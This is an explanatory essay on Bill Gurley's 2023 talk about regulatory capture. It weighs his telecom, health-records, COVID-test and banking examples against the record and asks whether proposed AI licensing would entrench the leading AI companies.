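# Bill Gurley's "2,851 Miles" talk on regulatory capture and AI licensing

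## The talk and the theory behind it

"2,851 Miles" is a talk on regulatory capture that the American venture capitalist Bill Gurley gave at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2023. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or law comes to serve the industry it governs rather than the public. Gurley argued that regulation in the United States tends to protect incumbents, the companies already established in a market, and that AI companies stood to benefit in the same way from the rules they were then asking Washington for. The summit is an offshoot of the *All-In* podcast, which released the recording as an episode on 15 September, according to Notescast's *All-In Summit* (2023).

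The talk's title refers to the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, D.C., according to the main press account, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023). The straight-line distance is about 2,430 miles, so Gurley's figure fits a road route.

Gurley worked as a computer engineer at Compaq and then spent four years as a technology analyst in investment banking, according to the McCombs School of Business's profile *Bill Gurley*. He later became a general partner at Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and backed companies including Uber, Zillow, Grubhub and OpenTable. Uber is the most relevant here because it grew by fighting local taxi licensing, which showed Gurley a regulated market from the newcomer's side. He sat on its board, and Hempel (2013), in *A different kind of tall tale*, described him advising its chief executive, Travis Kalanick,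 on a cheaper version of what was then a limousine service. Gurley also had a financial stake in newcomers, and Mollman notes that venture capitalists may profit if the AI startups they fund can challenge the leaders.

Gurley gave the talk at a busy time for AI policy. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and was widely thought to be far ahead of its rivals. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Gurley and most of the press loosely call this "open source". OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for regulation in May, and in the week of the summit Senator Chuck Schumer gathered the heads of the largest technology companies for a closed meeting on AI. One idea under discussion was AI licensing, which would require government permission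 to build or release certain AI models. It would mainly affect the companies that train the most capable models, known in recent state laws as frontier developers.

### What Gurley said

Gurley began with a story about access. For years he had wanted nothing to do with government. Then a problem came up that he could not avoid, and a Washington lawyer explained how one gets a meeting with a congressman. According to TubeGraph, a site that makes automatic outlines of videos, the price was a $5,000 check from each of ten or twelve people, and spouses could pay without coming to the meeting. (The outline garbles some figures elsewhere, so the sums are less certain than the story.)

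Case studies fill most of the talk. Gurley started with Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment whose city-wide Wi-Fi Verizon and Comcast opposed, and with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Later he discussed the scarcity of new banks after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, the 2009 subsidies for electronic health records, and the price of COVID-19 rapid tests. Between these two sets of examples, he quoted the economist George Stigler and had the audience shout back, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" He then said that captured rules usually limit who may enter a market and protect prices. Economists use the term "barrier to entry" for a cost or rule that a new company must overcome before it can compete. In his account, influence comes through money, time spent around officials, and the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it regulates.

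Gurley discussed AI only briefly. He said the leading companies were "spreading a negative open-source message", and he thought they did so "because they know it's their biggest threat". Startups that build on a model that is free to download can compete without first matching OpenAI's or Google's spending. A rule against such models would remove that option. He warned that killing innovation would also kill prosperity, and ended with the point behind the talk's title, that Silicon Valley had succeeded "because it's so f–king far away from Washington, D.C."

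The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, called Gurley's presentation "two talks in one", the first about the damage regulatory capture does and the second about premature regulation of AI. That description is fair. Nearly all of the evidence is in the first part, while the second is a forecast.

Gurley also proposed remedies, though he had little confidence in them. In the onstage conversation after the talk, he called for "massive transparency". OpenSecrets, a nonprofit, already tracks money in politics, and he wanted the law to require that kind of disclosure immediately: "Like the minute a check lands, everyone knows." According to TubeGraph's outline, he also called the revolving door a massive problem, with senators leaving office to earn millions as lobbyists. He said it would help to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court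 decision that let corporations and unions spend unlimited amounts on independent election advertising. In the talk itself, he had urged Congress to adopt a maxim from medicine, "first, do no harm". He credited the idea to a senator the outline calls "Monahan", almost certainly Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. His example was the closing of mental hospitals in the 1960s, which he linked to homelessness today.

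### Stigler's argument, step by step

The slogan about incumbents summarizes an argument that Stigler made in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler taught at the University of Chicago and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1982. He treated regulation as something that industries buy and politicians sell, and asked what each side wants. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

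In Stigler's theory, industries are the buyers of regulation, and they want the state's power to coerce, which no company can lawfully use. He listed four uses an industry might have for that power: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones (butter producers would like less margarine and more bread), and legally enforced price-fixing. Cash is usually not the best of these for existing companies, because a subsidy draws in new ones, which share it until little remains. A barrier to entry keeps the gain with the existing companies. Stigler explained the American quotas on imported oil this way. They cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well, except that refiners would have had to split the cash with every newcomer. He also noted that the Civil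 Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the number of licensed interstate motor carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight hauled by trucks grew immensely.

Stigler argues that a democracy will sell such things even though the losers have far more votes, because elections are a poor check on any single rule. People vote rarely and on everything at once, including matters they know nothing about. Learning about one rule usually takes a voter more effort than the money at stake is worth, so a small loss spread over many people goes almost unnoticed. Politicians, meanwhile, need votes and money, and an industry can supply some of both. A legislator who turns down ten large industries will face ten sets of donors looking for a replacement, and cannot count on thanks from the people who each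 saved a few dollars. ProMarket (2021), a publication of Chicago's Stigler Center, credits the economist Mancur Olson with the point that a compact group of producers can act together more easily than a scattered public can.

In an invented example, four companies sell a service to a little over a million households at a price that just covers their costs. They propose a licence that would keep new companies out, which would let them charge $6 a year more. A million households would pay the increase, bringing in $6 million a year, or $1.5 million for each company. If the lobbying campaign costs $1 million, any one of the four could pay for all of it and be ahead within the year. Each household has only $6 a year at stake. Reading the bill and writing to a legislator would take an evening, and one letter will almost certainly change nothing, so hardly anyone writes. If every household gave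 $2, they would have double the companies' budget, but each does better by keeping its $2 and hoping that the others pay. The licence passes, and another 50,000 households give up the service because of the higher price. They lose, say, $3 of value each, a total of $150,000 that nobody else gains.

Because of the last sum, an industry's gain is smaller than the damage to everyone else, as Stigler put it. Gurley made the same point when he called capture a net loss for society, according to TubeGraph's outline.

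Stigler's account also gives a way to rank Gurley's remedies. Instant disclosure should weaken the industry's advantage by making it easier for citizens to learn what is going on, though a household with $6 at stake may not look even when looking takes no effort. Limits on the revolving door also fit the account, because Stigler thought one had to stop rewarding commissioners for serving the industry. "First, do no harm" ranks lowest. Stigler had no patience with reformers who preach to commissioners, and thought such preaching ignored the source of the commission's political support.

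Stigler had thin evidence for his claim that industries, "as a rule", obtain the regulation they live under and that it mainly serves them. He allowed exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and ran two statistical tests. The better one looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads made longer hauls and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. The other test looked at the licensing of eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians. More than half of its estimates were statistically insignificant, and Stigler admitted that the results were "not robust". According to an essay in ProMarket, Stigler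 "overclaims" with the phrase "as a rule".

Stigler and Gurley differ on which companies regulation favors. Stigler thought it benefits all the companies it shields from new competitors, and he expected politics to favor the small ones among them. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent. Gurley, again according to TubeGraph's outline, cited 1999 Morgan Stanley research that found landmark regulation tends to raise returns for an industry's largest companies. That may be true, but it needs evidence beyond Stigler's work.

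### What counts as capture

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, proposed a less strict version of the theory in 1976. In his model, a politician sets the regulated price to win the most combined support from producers and consumers. If the price starts at the monopoly level, a small cut barely hurts the industry, because profits change little near their maximum, and it wins over some consumers, so the politician makes the cut. Producers still benefit from regulation in this model, but they don't get everything they want. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman's later view leaves even more room for useful rules. Requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective, for example, may benefit patients on balance, even though large companies can bear the cost far more easily than small ones.

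Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that rules often have two kinds of supporter. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it shut their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the ban, and the bootleggers had profits to spend on politics. "Bootleggers and Baptists" both supports and limits an argument like Gurley's. Some people may profit from a rule that others sincerely support, but that profit does not show that the sincere supporters are wrong.

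Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give the most careful account of how to prove capture. They use the word only for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore define the public interest specifically enough that others could show the definition to be wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest toward the industry's, and that the industry pushed on purpose and hard enough to have plausibly caused much of the move. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because nearly every regulation shifts income and so benefits someone.

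Carpenter and Moss's favorite cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the new commission would come to adopt the railroads' views. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss argue that it proves only that one interested observer predicted it. Gurley's talk relies a good deal on similar stories and quotations.

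Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak. If the invented licence also prevented accidents that would cost the households $8 million a year, the four companies would have lobbied just as hard and would collect the same $6 million, but the households would be $1.85 million a year better off than with no licence. This is weak capture, because the public would do better with a safety rule that let newcomers in but worse with no licence at all. Capture is strong when the public would do better with no rule or an entirely new one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is much rarer. If they are right, evidence that an industry shaped a rule is more often a reason to repair the rule than to keep government out.

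Applied strictly, Carpenter and Moss's definition would clear some agencies that have been captured. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss themselves concede that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the best American candidate, may not fully meet it. A looser version is enough for judging Gurley's examples, based on who wanted the rule, who gained from it, and whether the public lost. Draft bills and lobbying records can show who wanted it, and prices and market shares before and after give some idea of who gained. Whether the public lost is harder to settle, because it depends on what would have happened without the rule.

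## Gurley's case studies checked against the record

The record supports some of Gurley's examples better than others. The state laws against city broadband come closest to what he described. In the other cases, he usually identified a real problem, but there is little or no evidence that an industry used its money to get the rule.

### City Wi-Fi

Tropos Networks made outdoor Wi-Fi units that passed a signal from one light pole to the next, so a city could cover its downtown without running a cable to each unit. By Gurley's account, mayors wanted these networks for public safety, for economic development and for residents without broadband. Philadelphia had the best-known plan. According to TubeGraph, Gurley said that Verizon pushed a bill through the Pennsylvania legislature to block the plan, and that telecom lobbyists drafted the text that reached Governor Ed Rendell. AT&T then joined,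 and within two years the companies got municipal broadband outlawed in more than 22 states. Gurley compared taking on Comcast's chief lobbyist to "a second grader challenging Michael Jordan".

Pennsylvania did pass such a law in November 2004. A city that wanted to sell broadband first had to ask the local telephone company to provide it, and could go ahead only if the company declined. The law didn't stop Philadelphia, because Verizon waived its right of first refusal there as the bill became law. In 2005 the city picked the internet provider EarthLink to build the network at EarthLink's own expense, partly with Tropos equipment.

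EarthLink gave up on its Philadelphia network in 2008. The signal did not pass through walls well, the network needed more units than planned, and only about 6,000 customers had signed up. The company had already backed out of similar plans in San Francisco and Houston. The Philadelphia network therefore failed because too few people would pay for it, not because of the law Gurley blamed.

His count of states also needs qualifying. Some of the laws are older than the fight over Philadelphia (Missouri's dates from 1997), and many restrict city networks without banning them. About 16 states still have restrictions. Several others, including Arkansas, Washington and Colorado, have repealed or loosened theirs.

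Even so, Pennsylvania's law and others like it meet the looser test for capture. Telephone and cable companies lobbied for them and gained protection from a competitor. Some evidence also suggests that the public lost. In 2010 the city-owned electric utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, began selling much faster internet service than most Americans could buy, but state law kept it from serving neighboring areas that wanted it. City networks can lose taxpayers' money, which gives legislators a legitimate reason for caution, but requiring a public vote would address that concern without giving the telephone company first claim.

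### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress said the Telecommunications Act of 1996 would promote competition and speed up new technology. Gurley argued that it did the opposite. He said the four largest telecom companies' market share rose from 48 percent in 1996 to 85 percent four or five years later. He also said telecom equipment, once 15 percent of venture capital investment, fell below 1 percent within ten years.

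The Act is an odd example of regulation protecting incumbents, because much of it removed barriers to entry. It ended legal monopolies in local telephone service and made the incumbents lease parts of their networks to newcomers. The regional telephone companies could sell long-distance service once they had opened their local markets. By 2005, newcomers had nearly a fifth of local lines.

Meanwhile, the large companies were buying each other. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX in 1997 and GTE in 2000, becoming Verizon. SBC bought Pacific Telesis and Ameritech. Federal officials reviewed these mergers one at a time and could have opposed them. How much concentration rose depends on which market is measured, because local, long-distance and mobile service had different leaders in 1996.

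The dot-com crash complicates the investment figure. American venture investment fell from about $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. That drop alone does not explain why telecom's share also fell, but telecom was hit harder than most industries. Carriers had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable that they could not fill with traffic, and WorldCom and Global Crossing both went bankrupt in 2002. The surviving carriers had little reason to buy equipment, especially from startups. Investment in telecom equipment had risen in the first years after the Act, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act drove investors away.

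A better version of Gurley's argument would start after 1996. The regional companies fought the leasing rules in court for years, and in 2004 a federal appeals court threw out the most important of them. Many newcomers then lost the access they depended on, and fewer carriers meant fewer customers for an equipment startup. But in that version, the harm came from weakening a rule that had helped newcomers, so the case gives little support to the claim that regulation is the incumbent's friend.

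### Epic and the health-records subsidies

Gurley gave the Epic Systems case a ten in what he called the Olympics of regulatory capture. Epic, a private company in Wisconsin, is the largest American seller of electronic health record software. The HITECH Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus, paid doctors and hospitals to adopt this kind of software. Gurley put the cost at $38 billion. He said each doctor got $44,000 for buying a system and another $17,000 for proving "meaningful use" of it.

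He thought Epic had arranged this. Its chief executive, Judith Faulkner, was a major donor to Barack Obama and, he said, the only corporate representative on Obama's health IT council. A new federal office, ONC, decided which features the software needed, and Gurley speculated that it had worked from Epic's feature set. Epic's smaller rivals then paid record fines for lacking those features.

Gurley's account of the council is mostly wrong. Faulkner sat on the Health Information Technology Policy Committee, which had a seat for a software vendor. She was appointed by the acting head of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, rather than by Obama (GAO, 2009). A vice president of the insurer WellPoint joined at the same time, so Faulkner was not the only corporate member. The law that created the subsidies also created the committee, so she could not have used her seat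 to get the subsidies passed. The committee had 20 members and could only make recommendations. In 2014 the vendor seat went to the chief executive of Cerner, then Epic's main rival (GAO, 2014).

A seat was still worth having, because the committee advised on what doctors had to do to get paid. The industry also had other ties to the White House. Glen Tullman, who ran Epic's competitor Allscripts, had advised Obama's 2008 campaign on health technology. Yet Epic outgrew Allscripts, so political access alone poorly explains which company won.

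eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million in 2017 over how it had passed a certification test, not for selling an incomplete product. Certified software had to look up any drug code in a complete database. The government alleged that the company had instead typed only the 16 codes used in the test into its software, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. A software technician who had worked for New York City brought the original lawsuit as a whistleblower and received about $30 million.

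Greenway Health settled for $57.25 million in 2019. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million* alleges that Greenway used a similar trick, altering the software it submitted for testing so that it seemed to handle the required medical vocabulary. The government also accused both companies of paying customers to recommend their products.

Practice Fusion's case was the worst. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid company. Practice Fusion had asked the company for nearly $1 million to build an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had lied to get its software certified. Apart from what Practice Fusion admitted, all these claims remain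 allegations, and no court found the companies liable.

Gurley was partly right about the fines. Missing features mattered in all three cases, but certification was voluntary, so a company without those features could have stayed out of the program. The government pursued these companies for allegedly cheating to get certified. All three settlements also came during Donald Trump's first term, when the government was unlikely to be doing favors for an Obama donor.

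Certified software had to let doctors export patient records, which worked against incumbents by making it easier to switch vendors. A list of requirements written to protect Epic would probably have left this one out. According to the government, eClinicalWorks did not meet the requirement, and Practice Fusion disabled its export feature after passing the test.

Gurley's case is strongest on startups, which often enter a market with a simple product that does a few things well. After 2009, a doctor who chose an uncertified product gave up as much as $44,000 in subsidies, so even a free one could cost more than a certified product. Stigler expected cash subsidies to attract newcomers who would share the money, but here certification limited who could share it. *A problem of Epic proportion*, an article on competition in the records market, argues that HITECH's urgent deadlines rewarded vendors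 that already had the capacity and experience to install large systems.

Bill Russell, a former chief information officer of a 16-hospital system, thinks Epic won for other reasons. In *Why is Epic so Dominant in the Industry*, Russell (2023) recalled that Epic was the only vendor at the time with one system for both hospitals and clinics. It also had fewer failed installations than its rivals, partly because it refused to sell to hospitals that would not follow its plan. Later, hospitals using Epic could share records with each other more easily and hire nurses who already knew the software, which made Epic more attractive to new customers. Russell concluded that the law gave Epic no unfair advantage. That goes a little too far, because a law that applies equally to every vendor can still favor the one that is ready first.

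Whatever the cause, the market is now concentrated. Altera Health's *Who actually comes last in an anticompetitive EHR Market?* (2026) points out that, by federal antitrust standards, the market went from "competitive" in 2012 to "highly concentrated" by 2021. Altera sells a competing product, but market share data support its claim. Epic had 43.7 percent of the acute-care hospital market in 2025, Oracle Health (which had bought Cerner) 21.9 percent and Meditech 14.7 percent, according to TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, and a market above 1,800 now counts as highly concentrated. The squares of these three shares alone add up to about 2,600.

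Epic clearly gained, and certification probably made entry harder. But there is little sign that Epic wrote the rules, and the public got at least part of what it paid for. Fewer than a tenth of hospitals had electronic records before 2008, and about 96 percent had them a decade later. Many doctors dislike the software, and Gurley quoted Obama calling the program the most disappointing part of Obamacare, though it was part of the stimulus, passed a year earlier. At most this looks like weak capture, where the remedy is a better rule. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR 2025) even describes the older vendors' market power as "unregulated".

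### COVID-19 antigen tests

Gurley's last big case compared rapid tests in Europe and the United States. Germany evaluated 122 tests and passed 96, and Germans could buy one for 75 euro cents. Americans had three main sellers, Abbott, Quidel and Becton Dickinson, and paid far more. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official in charge of approving tests, Timothy Stenzel, had worked at Abbott for four years.

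The German numbers are correct, but they come from an evaluation of tests that were already legal to sell, not from a generous licensing system. The Paul Ehrlich Institute, a federal agency, ran the evaluation between September 2020 and April 2021, when European rules let manufacturers certify such tests themselves. More than a fifth of the tests failed, so the system that gave Germany low prices and plenty of choice also let some bad tests onto the shelves.

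The two countries also measured detection rates in different groups. To pass in Germany, a test had to detect at least 75 percent of samples that contained a lot of virus. The FDA generally wanted a test to detect at least 80 percent of everyone who tested positive by PCR, a laboratory method that picks up even traces of virus. A rapid test that catches 95 percent of people with a lot of virus and 40 percent of people with little would pass easily in Germany. If a third of PCR-positive patients have little virus, the same test would catch only about 77 percent of the whole group and miss the American target.

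That difference offers an explanation other than capture. Michael Mina, then a professor at Harvard, argued that rapid tests are very good at finding contagious people, which is what matters for stopping an epidemic. The FDA judged them as medical devices for diagnosing patients, and he wanted a separate route for public-health tests, according to Summify's *Michael Mina*. The agency had also just had trouble with looser rules. In March 2020 it let companies sell antibody tests with little review, and by May it had to tighten the rules because many were unreliable.

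The American market did open up, though slowly. The FDA authorized Abbott's $5, 15-minute test in August 2020 (Agarwala and Chokshi 2020). That December it authorized the first home test that needed no prescription, and about a dozen were available by the end of 2021. When the government began mailing free tests to households in January 2022, its largest contract went to iHealth, a newcomer that was not one of Gurley's three companies. That would have been unlikely if the FDA had been working for Abbott.

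Stenzel's old job is weak evidence too, because an office that reviews diagnostic tests will naturally hire people who have worked on them. Showing capture would require review files in which the FDA held Abbott's competitors to a tougher standard.

The size of the price gap is uncertain. Gurley said American tests cost six times as much as British ones, according to TubeGraph. Summify's outline of the talk gives the American price as $23.99 for seven tests, or $3.43 each, which is a little more than double the British price of $1.50 to $1.60. But Abbott's home test commonly came in boxes of two at about $23.99, or $12 a test, which is nearly eight times the British price. Americans paid more on either figure, and in 2021 they often could not find a test at all, so the public very probably lost. Excessive caution at the FDA would be enough to explain that loss.

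### New banks after Dodd-Frank

Gurley also pointed out that Americans almost stopped founding banks after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms became law in 2010. The number of new banks did fall, from more than 100 a year before the financial crisis to almost none. But interest rates were also near zero, and a small bank makes much of its money on the gap between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, modeled decisions to open banks from 1976 to 2013 and estimated that at least 75 percent of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation.

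Regulation may still have done some of the damage. One likely cause is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's decision in 2009, before Dodd-Frank, to supervise new banks more closely for their first seven years instead of three. It did this because young banks were failing at a high rate. The decision may have been a mistake, but it does not suggest that the big banks had asked for it.

### What cases chosen for failure can show

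Gurley picked his cases because they went badly. A speaker could fill half an hour with the five worst cases whether industry had captured 20 of 1,000 major federal rules or 600. Such cases can show that capture happens and how it works, but not how common it is. A reader of the newsletter Not Boring complained about this soon after the summit, and added that the economist Larry Summers had needed to remind Gurley that good regulation exists.

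The 1999 Morgan Stanley report could have helped because it apparently looked at major legislation as a group. It found that the largest companies had higher returns and that many attempts to increase competition failed. But shares in large American companies did very well in the late 1990s, so the report would need to show that these companies outperformed equally large ones in industries Congress had left alone. One of TubeGraph's outlines also describes the failed attempts as deregulation. If the largest companies do better whether Congress loosens or tightens the rules, their size may matter more than regulation does.

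Blank answered Gurley by listing Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and SpaceX as startups that beat regulated markets. His list is also selective, but in the opposite direction, because nobody can name the companies that never started because a rule deterred their founders. A fair test would follow a set of rules chosen before anyone knew their results, tracking entry, prices and the harm each rule was meant to prevent.

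Such a test would have to count the rules that help newcomers, and one of those rules made Tropos possible. In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission opened several radio bands to new kinds of wireless devices that people could use without a license. Wi-Fi later developed in one of those bands.

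## Would licensing protect the leading AI companies?

Wi-Fi needed no license, but in May 2023, four months before Gurley's talk, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to require licenses for the most powerful AI models.

### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy invited each witness to name two or three reforms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. The agency would also set safety tests, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent auditors would check whether each model met the standards.

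Senator Jon Ossoff asked which AI models should need a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need licensing. He meant it for later systems closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

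Altman also thought the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Startups and open-source projects would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

Some of Altman's other answers fit Gurley's suspicions better. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to be able to build the best models. Altman saw "benefits and danger", and said one benefit was having fewer companies to watch. When Kennedy asked who could run the new rules, Altman turned down the job and offered to recommend people. Anyone who shares Gurley's view of the revolving door would worry about a regulator that hired people OpenAI recommended.

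The industry was divided, though. IBM's Christina Montgomery argued against a new agency and wanted rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of the AI companies, supported an agency but warned the senators about regulatory capture, using that term. If the burden was heavy enough, he said, "only the big players can do it". The senators had therefore heard Gurley's main point before he gave his talk. Several of them still liked the idea of an agency. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Booker among those in favor.

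Gurley sometimes gets credit for comparing Altman's agency to the Atomic Energy Commission and warning that it would make the software industry resemble "Big Pharma". TubeGraph places those remarks about 28 minutes into the recording, but Blank says the talk lasted only 24 minutes, so they came from the conversation afterward. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, described other venture capitalists joining Gurley onstage, where they joked that the government would review code and that product managers would have to travel to Washington to get new features approved. Any of them could have made the remarks, so it is safer not to attribute them to Gurley.

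Welch introduced the nuclear comparison at the hearing, saying that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a license. Altman called this "a great analogy". Altman himself cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global standards.

### Gurley's argument and a worked example

Gurley argues, roughly, that the leading AI companies are asking for rules and disparaging open-weight models to officials because those models are their main threat. He concludes that the rules they get will keep rivals out, and that a license would be an obvious way to do it.

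OpenAI was asking for rules. At Schumer's closed meeting, all the executives raised their hands when he asked whether the government needed to regulate AI, according to Lazzaro, but this committed their companies to very little.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to dislike openness. Mollman reports that in March 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was a more salient reason than safety for its move away from open source. That explains why OpenAI kept its own models closed, but it does not show what the company told officials about other companies' models.

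Gurley's claim about a "negative open-source message" has the least support. In the Senate, Altman called the work of the open-source community "amazing". The criticism of open-source models there came from Marcus, who linked one to a suicide and called another open-source program, AutoGPT, frightening. Executives may have been harsher in private, but Gurley would need to show that.

Whether a license keeps rivals out depends largely on which companies need one. Suppose testing, lawyers and paperwork cost every licensed company $5 million a year. A startup with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent.

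If companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt, the startup pays nothing and its large competitor still pays $5 million, so the rule slightly favors the startup. A company that has just passed $500 million pays 1 percent of its revenue, which is annoying but unlikely to stop it from growing.

Waiting for approval could cost a startup more than complying with the rules. If approval takes six months, a startup that spends $2 million a month will spend $12 million while it waits. A large company can keep selling its previous model in the meantime. An exemption solves this problem too, but only for companies that stay below the threshold.

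The exemption is much less useful to the startups Gurley had in mind, which would build on someone else's free model. Meta, which released Llama 2, is one of the largest companies in the world and would need a license under almost any threshold. If that license required Meta to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Meta could not release the weights, because it cannot delete other people's copies. The startups would then lose the free model even though they needed no license themselves. Altman wanted an agency that could revoke licenses, which works well for a model on a company's own servers but badly for one that thousands of people have downloaded.

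### The case against Gurley

OpenAI could profit from a license and still be right that powerful models need one, as Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory suggests. Altman told the Senate that he owned no equity in OpenAI, but the company had an interest whether or not he held shares. A better test is what the license would require. A requirement that the leading companies already meet, and that does little for safety, would be good evidence for Gurley's argument.

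Lazzaro in turn questioned the motives of Gurley, whose firm, Benchmark, presents itself as focused on AI startups. That stake doesn't prove Gurley wrong, just as OpenAI's interest doesn't prove Altman wrong. It matters most for claims that rest only on Gurley's word, such as his account of what AI companies say in private meetings.

She also said critics thought some senators opposed AI rules because large technology companies had lobbied against them, or at least for rules that would barely affect those companies. This point is harder for Gurley to answer because, if the critics were right, many incumbents preferred no rules to rules that would protect them.

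Blank shared Gurley's suspicion that the AI companies went to Congress to "lock-in their lead", and compared them to AT&T, which argued in 1921 that telephone service was a natural monopoly and then kept its protected position for 63 years. The comparison is weak, because Altman asked for a license that any company could earn by passing the tests. The comparison would hold only if almost no other company could pass them.

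Blank disagreed mainly with the advice to stay far from Washington. He argued that a startup in a regulated market needs a lobbying strategy from its first day, along with outside advisers, investors who know the field and eventually its own government-affairs staff. In his view, one or two meetings with a congressman might get a call returned, but a startup needs a sustained presence to change anything.

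That is sensible advice for a founder, but it supports Gurley's economic argument. Advisers, lobbyists and staff are fixed costs too, and they burden the smallest companies most. Blank added that a startup that learns the rules can use them as a "defensible moat". This gives a newcomer that gets past the barrier a reason to want it kept.

In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) argued that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but thought food safety laws still left the public better off. He also noted that the car industry is somewhat concentrated, but not mainly because of regulation.

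He was answering David Sacks, an *All-In* host and former White House AI adviser, who had accused the AI company Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Sacks warned that an AI agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content.

Restaurant inspectors know what a clean kitchen looks like, whereas an AI agency would have to judge dangers that researchers are still learning to measure. Sacks's worry about queues is therefore reasonable. But the DMV, the state office that licenses drivers, is a poor example of capture, because it licenses nearly everyone who passes a simple test and doesn't limit the number of drivers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example, is a more worrying model because it kept new airlines out. Published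 tests and a firm deadline for decisions would keep an AI agency closer to the DMV.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company tries to support proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of these proposals exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. The worked example suggests that such exemptions help. They don't resolve how to treat open-weight models from large companies, though Amodei said he wanted to "leave room" for those while dealing with their particular risks.

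Those risks are the hardest problem for Gurley's argument. If someone misuses a closed model, its developer can block the account, change the model or withdraw it. Altman told the Senate, for example, that OpenAI could detect a user who was generating misleading tweets in bulk. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on the user's own computer, even if the developer discovers a danger after release. A skilled user can also retrain such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

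Supporters of open weights answer that outside researchers can study such models and find their faults, and that most new releases add little to what is already available. They also fear leaving the technology to a few companies. Sacks called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". These are good reasons to leave most open-weight models alone, and Llama 2 was not dangerous enough to justify a license. But these reasons are much weaker for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testing such a model before release makes sense, even if OpenAI would gain from it.

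### What the companies did next

Gurley expected the leading companies to keep seeking rules that would shut out their rivals, but OpenAI had already sought lighter rules in Europe. Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company sent European officials a paper in 2022 arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk" under the planned AI Act. That label brings extensive testing and documentation duties. The final law does not automatically apply it to such systems. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

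The "high-risk" label would have hurt small developers more than OpenAI, for the reason given in the worked example. A company that mainly wanted a barrier to entry might have welcomed the label, but OpenAI seems to have cared more about its own costs and freedom.

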